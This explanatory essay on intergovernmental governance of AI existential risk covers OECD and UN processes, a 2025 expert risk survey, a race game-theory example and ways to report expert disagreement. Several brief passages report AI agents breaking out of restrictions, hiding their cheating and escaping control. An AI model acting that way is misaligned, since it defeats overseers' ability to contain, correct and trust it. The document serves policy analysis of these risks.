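The concern that long-term risks distract from present ones is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. A person can worry about both without worrying less about either, but a meeting that spends time on one subject has less for the others. Whether this happens depends on how an organisation divides its work. When the Expert Group began, the OECD had separate groups on AI incidents, on risk and accountability, and on computing and climate. In June 2024 the Expert Group's members agreed to leave present and very near-term problems to groups like these. If they had dropped AGI, they might have spent the time on other distant possibilities rather than on biased hiring software. Subjects compete more directly at the UN's Global Dialogue, where they all share one agenda, but existential risk has been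 getting less attention there than other subjects.

### The case for preparation

The opposing argument does not depend on showing that a catastrophe is likely:

1. The worst outcomes cannot be undone, so governments cannot learn from the first one.
2. Safeguards take time to develop, and people need them before anyone builds the systems that make them necessary.
3. Preparing costs little compared with what humanity might lose.
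4. Intergovernmental bodies should therefore start preparing now, even though experts disagree about the probability.

The experts at the OECD's 2022 workshop put forward much of the case for acting. According to the OECD, they thought that safety had not kept up with capabilities, and that leaving AI to a few powerful companies could lead to "rushed, reactive policymaking once models are deployed".

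*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the reasoning with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The paper is partly a reply to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why people shouldn't care about short-term and long-term risks at once.

Without limits, this rule would oblige governments to prepare for any disaster that somebody can describe, including an alien invasion. It needs a minimum standard of evidence, such as a plausible mechanism and some early signs. The risk from AI meets that standard better than the risk of an alien invasion does, since AI agents have already broken out of their restrictions and tried to hide their cheating. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about where to set the minimum, which is a matter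 of judgement.

Early safeguards may also suit the wrong technology. A government that wrote detailed rules for advanced AI in 2015 would have designed them for systems that played board games and recognised photographs, and much of its work would have been useless for chatbots. General preparation, such as training officials to test AI or setting up a system for reporting accidents, stays useful for longer. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on an expert workshop, takes this broad approach and concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The range should also include a plateau in AI's capabilities. According to the OECD, members of the Expert Group noted in March 2025 that a plateau would probably mean a collapse of investment, which finance ministries might want to plan for.

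The claim that preparation has little downside holds only for some policies. Suppose a one-year ban on the most advanced AI would delay new medicines that save 100,000 lives a year. If the ban lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of today's eight billion people on average, and would be well worth the delay. If it lowered the chance by 1 in 100,000, it would save 80,000, fewer than would die because of the delay, unless one also counts future generations. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability. A testing office doesn't raise this problem, because it delays very little and costs only its staff's salaries.

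### What 272 experts thought preparation could achieve

The argument also depends on preparation working. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence on this, because its 272 experts estimated probabilities both for a scenario in which governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks and for one with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

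| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive race | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

On these figures, affordable measures would nearly halve the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, although none of the 24 risks in the survey fell below 5%. If the experts are even roughly right, the reduction in risk is well worth the cost of the measures.

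There are several reasons to doubt that they are. The questionnaire did not specify the measures, so different experts may have imagined different ones. It described them as cost-effective, which comes close to assuming that they work, and did not ask which would succeed. Only 20% of the 826 people whose replies the researchers could track took part, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to answer. In earlier forecasting tournaments, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people, while this survey counted those that killed a million, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is still a reason not to take 17% literally.

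The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their typical answers clustered around "substantial" harm, which for physical injury means fewer than 100 casualties, but their estimates of catastrophe varied widely, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misalignment. This supports the restraint camp's premise that existential risk is disputed, but it gives weaker support to their conclusion. A government can treat a risk as negligible only if it is confident that the worried experts are wrong, and a persistent dispute is a reason not to be confident.

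The case for restraint is therefore strongest against measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a worldwide ban, and weakest against inexpensive preparations such as testing and accident reports. Measures in between are harder to judge. A compulsory licence for the largest training runs, for example, might prevent a disaster or merely slow down useful products, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the probabilities that experts dispute.

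### Why agreement is hard even among the persuaded

Even if every government accepted the case for preparation, they might not agree on what to do. Where any member can veto a text, a few doubters are enough to block it. If each government independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, that sentence would have a 46% chance of being accepted by all 38 OECD members, but only a 2% chance of being accepted by all 193 UN members. In practice governments follow their allies and trade concessions, so these figures probably exaggerate the difficulty.

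According to the OECD, one member of the Expert Group argued in September 2023 that AI policy in a democracy should satisfy the majority first and accommodate everyone else later, because compromises between extremes take too long. That can work inside a country, where the outvoted minority still has to obey the law. But states outvoted in the General Assembly usually do not have to obey its resolutions, so the majority achieves little by passing them if the United States or China is opposed.

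Sovereignty is a further obstacle. A government that believes AI could escape human control may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, where they might learn military or commercial secrets. Governments give up little independence by sharing accident reports but much more by accepting measures that could stop a dangerous project, so the most useful agreements against an existential risk are also the hardest to reach.

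Rivalry can push two governments into an AI race even if both are equally convinced of the danger. Imagine two leading AI states that value each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. If both hold back, each gets 80. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 50. But each state that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which both get 0. The table gives the average result for one state.

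| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 80 | 18 |
| **Race** | 90 | 40 |

Racing gives a better result whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up with 40 each instead of 80, although both know that the risk of catastrophe is then 20%. If each racing state added 25 percentage points to the risk instead of 10, racing alone would be worth only 75, and a state would prefer the 80 from holding back if it was sure that its rival would too. If it expected the rival to race, it would still do better by racing, with 25 against 15. More alarming evidence would therefore help these governments only up to a point, after which they would mainly need a way to check on each other.

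The numbers are invented, but the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also attributed some of the most severe risks to race pressures and the advantages of moving first. Companies have the same problem, because a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

Countries outside the leading group may have their own reasons to refuse to sign an agreement. A worldwide limit on computing power might make AI safer, but it might also preserve the lead of the countries that already have the largest data centres. Kenya's government could accept that AI might escape control and still want something in return for signing, such as access to the best systems. The evidence also comes mostly from other regions, since 79% of the experts in the 2025 survey were from Europe or North America. Their nationality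 may well affect which risks they think the world should deal with first, though it has little bearing on whether an AI agent can evade its operators.

### How to publish a disagreement

Publishing the distribution of members' answers, as one expert suggested in November 2024, would let governments see disagreements that an average can hide. Suppose two experts rate the same risk on the five levels in the 2025 survey, where minor harm counts as 2, substantial harm as 3 and catastrophe as 5. One puts 20 points on minor harm and 80 on substantial harm. The other puts 40 on minor harm, 50 on substantial harm and 10 on catastrophe. Both average 2.8, so an official who saw only the averages would not know that only the second expert thinks there is any chance of a catastrophe.

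The distribution of answers still depends on who responded. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk in that survey, and in a group of 34, one person is 3% of the total. Experts may also give different answers because they understood the question differently. Repeated rounds help because someone who misread a definition can correct their answer after seeing the others' reasons, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

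Governments would learn more about why experts disagree from the "Oxford Process", which ends in a jointly agreed description of a dispute. On loss of control, both sides might accept that AI agents have broken out of their restrictions and that engineers have stopped them. Their main disagreement might be about whether a more capable agent could hide from people looking for it. A minister could fund research on that question, but couldn't tell from a chart of probabilities what to study.

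A good description would also separate disagreements about facts from those about values. Better data could show which groups of people AI is most likely to harm, but it cannot settle how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable. The drawback of the Oxford Process is that it restores a veto, since either side can reject drafts until only bland sentences are left. The OECD's promise to let members check its drafts was easier to keep, but it left the wording to the Secretariat.

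Members of the Expert Group also discussed keeping reports on the science of advanced AI separate from reports on policy. The UN separates the two. Its Scientific Panel has a role that is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026), and the panel's findings feed into the governments' Global Dialogue. A government can then accept a finding without committing to a response, so it has less reason to dispute it.

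The separation is never complete, because scientists judge what matters whenever they choose a subject. The panel wrote its first brief about an escaped AI agent, but it could have chosen errors in medical translation. Separation also makes it easy for governments to thank the scientists without responding to their findings, as they largely did in Geneva. If the Dialogue had to answer each of the panel's main findings in writing, governments could still decide to do nothing about loss of control, but they would have to give a reason.
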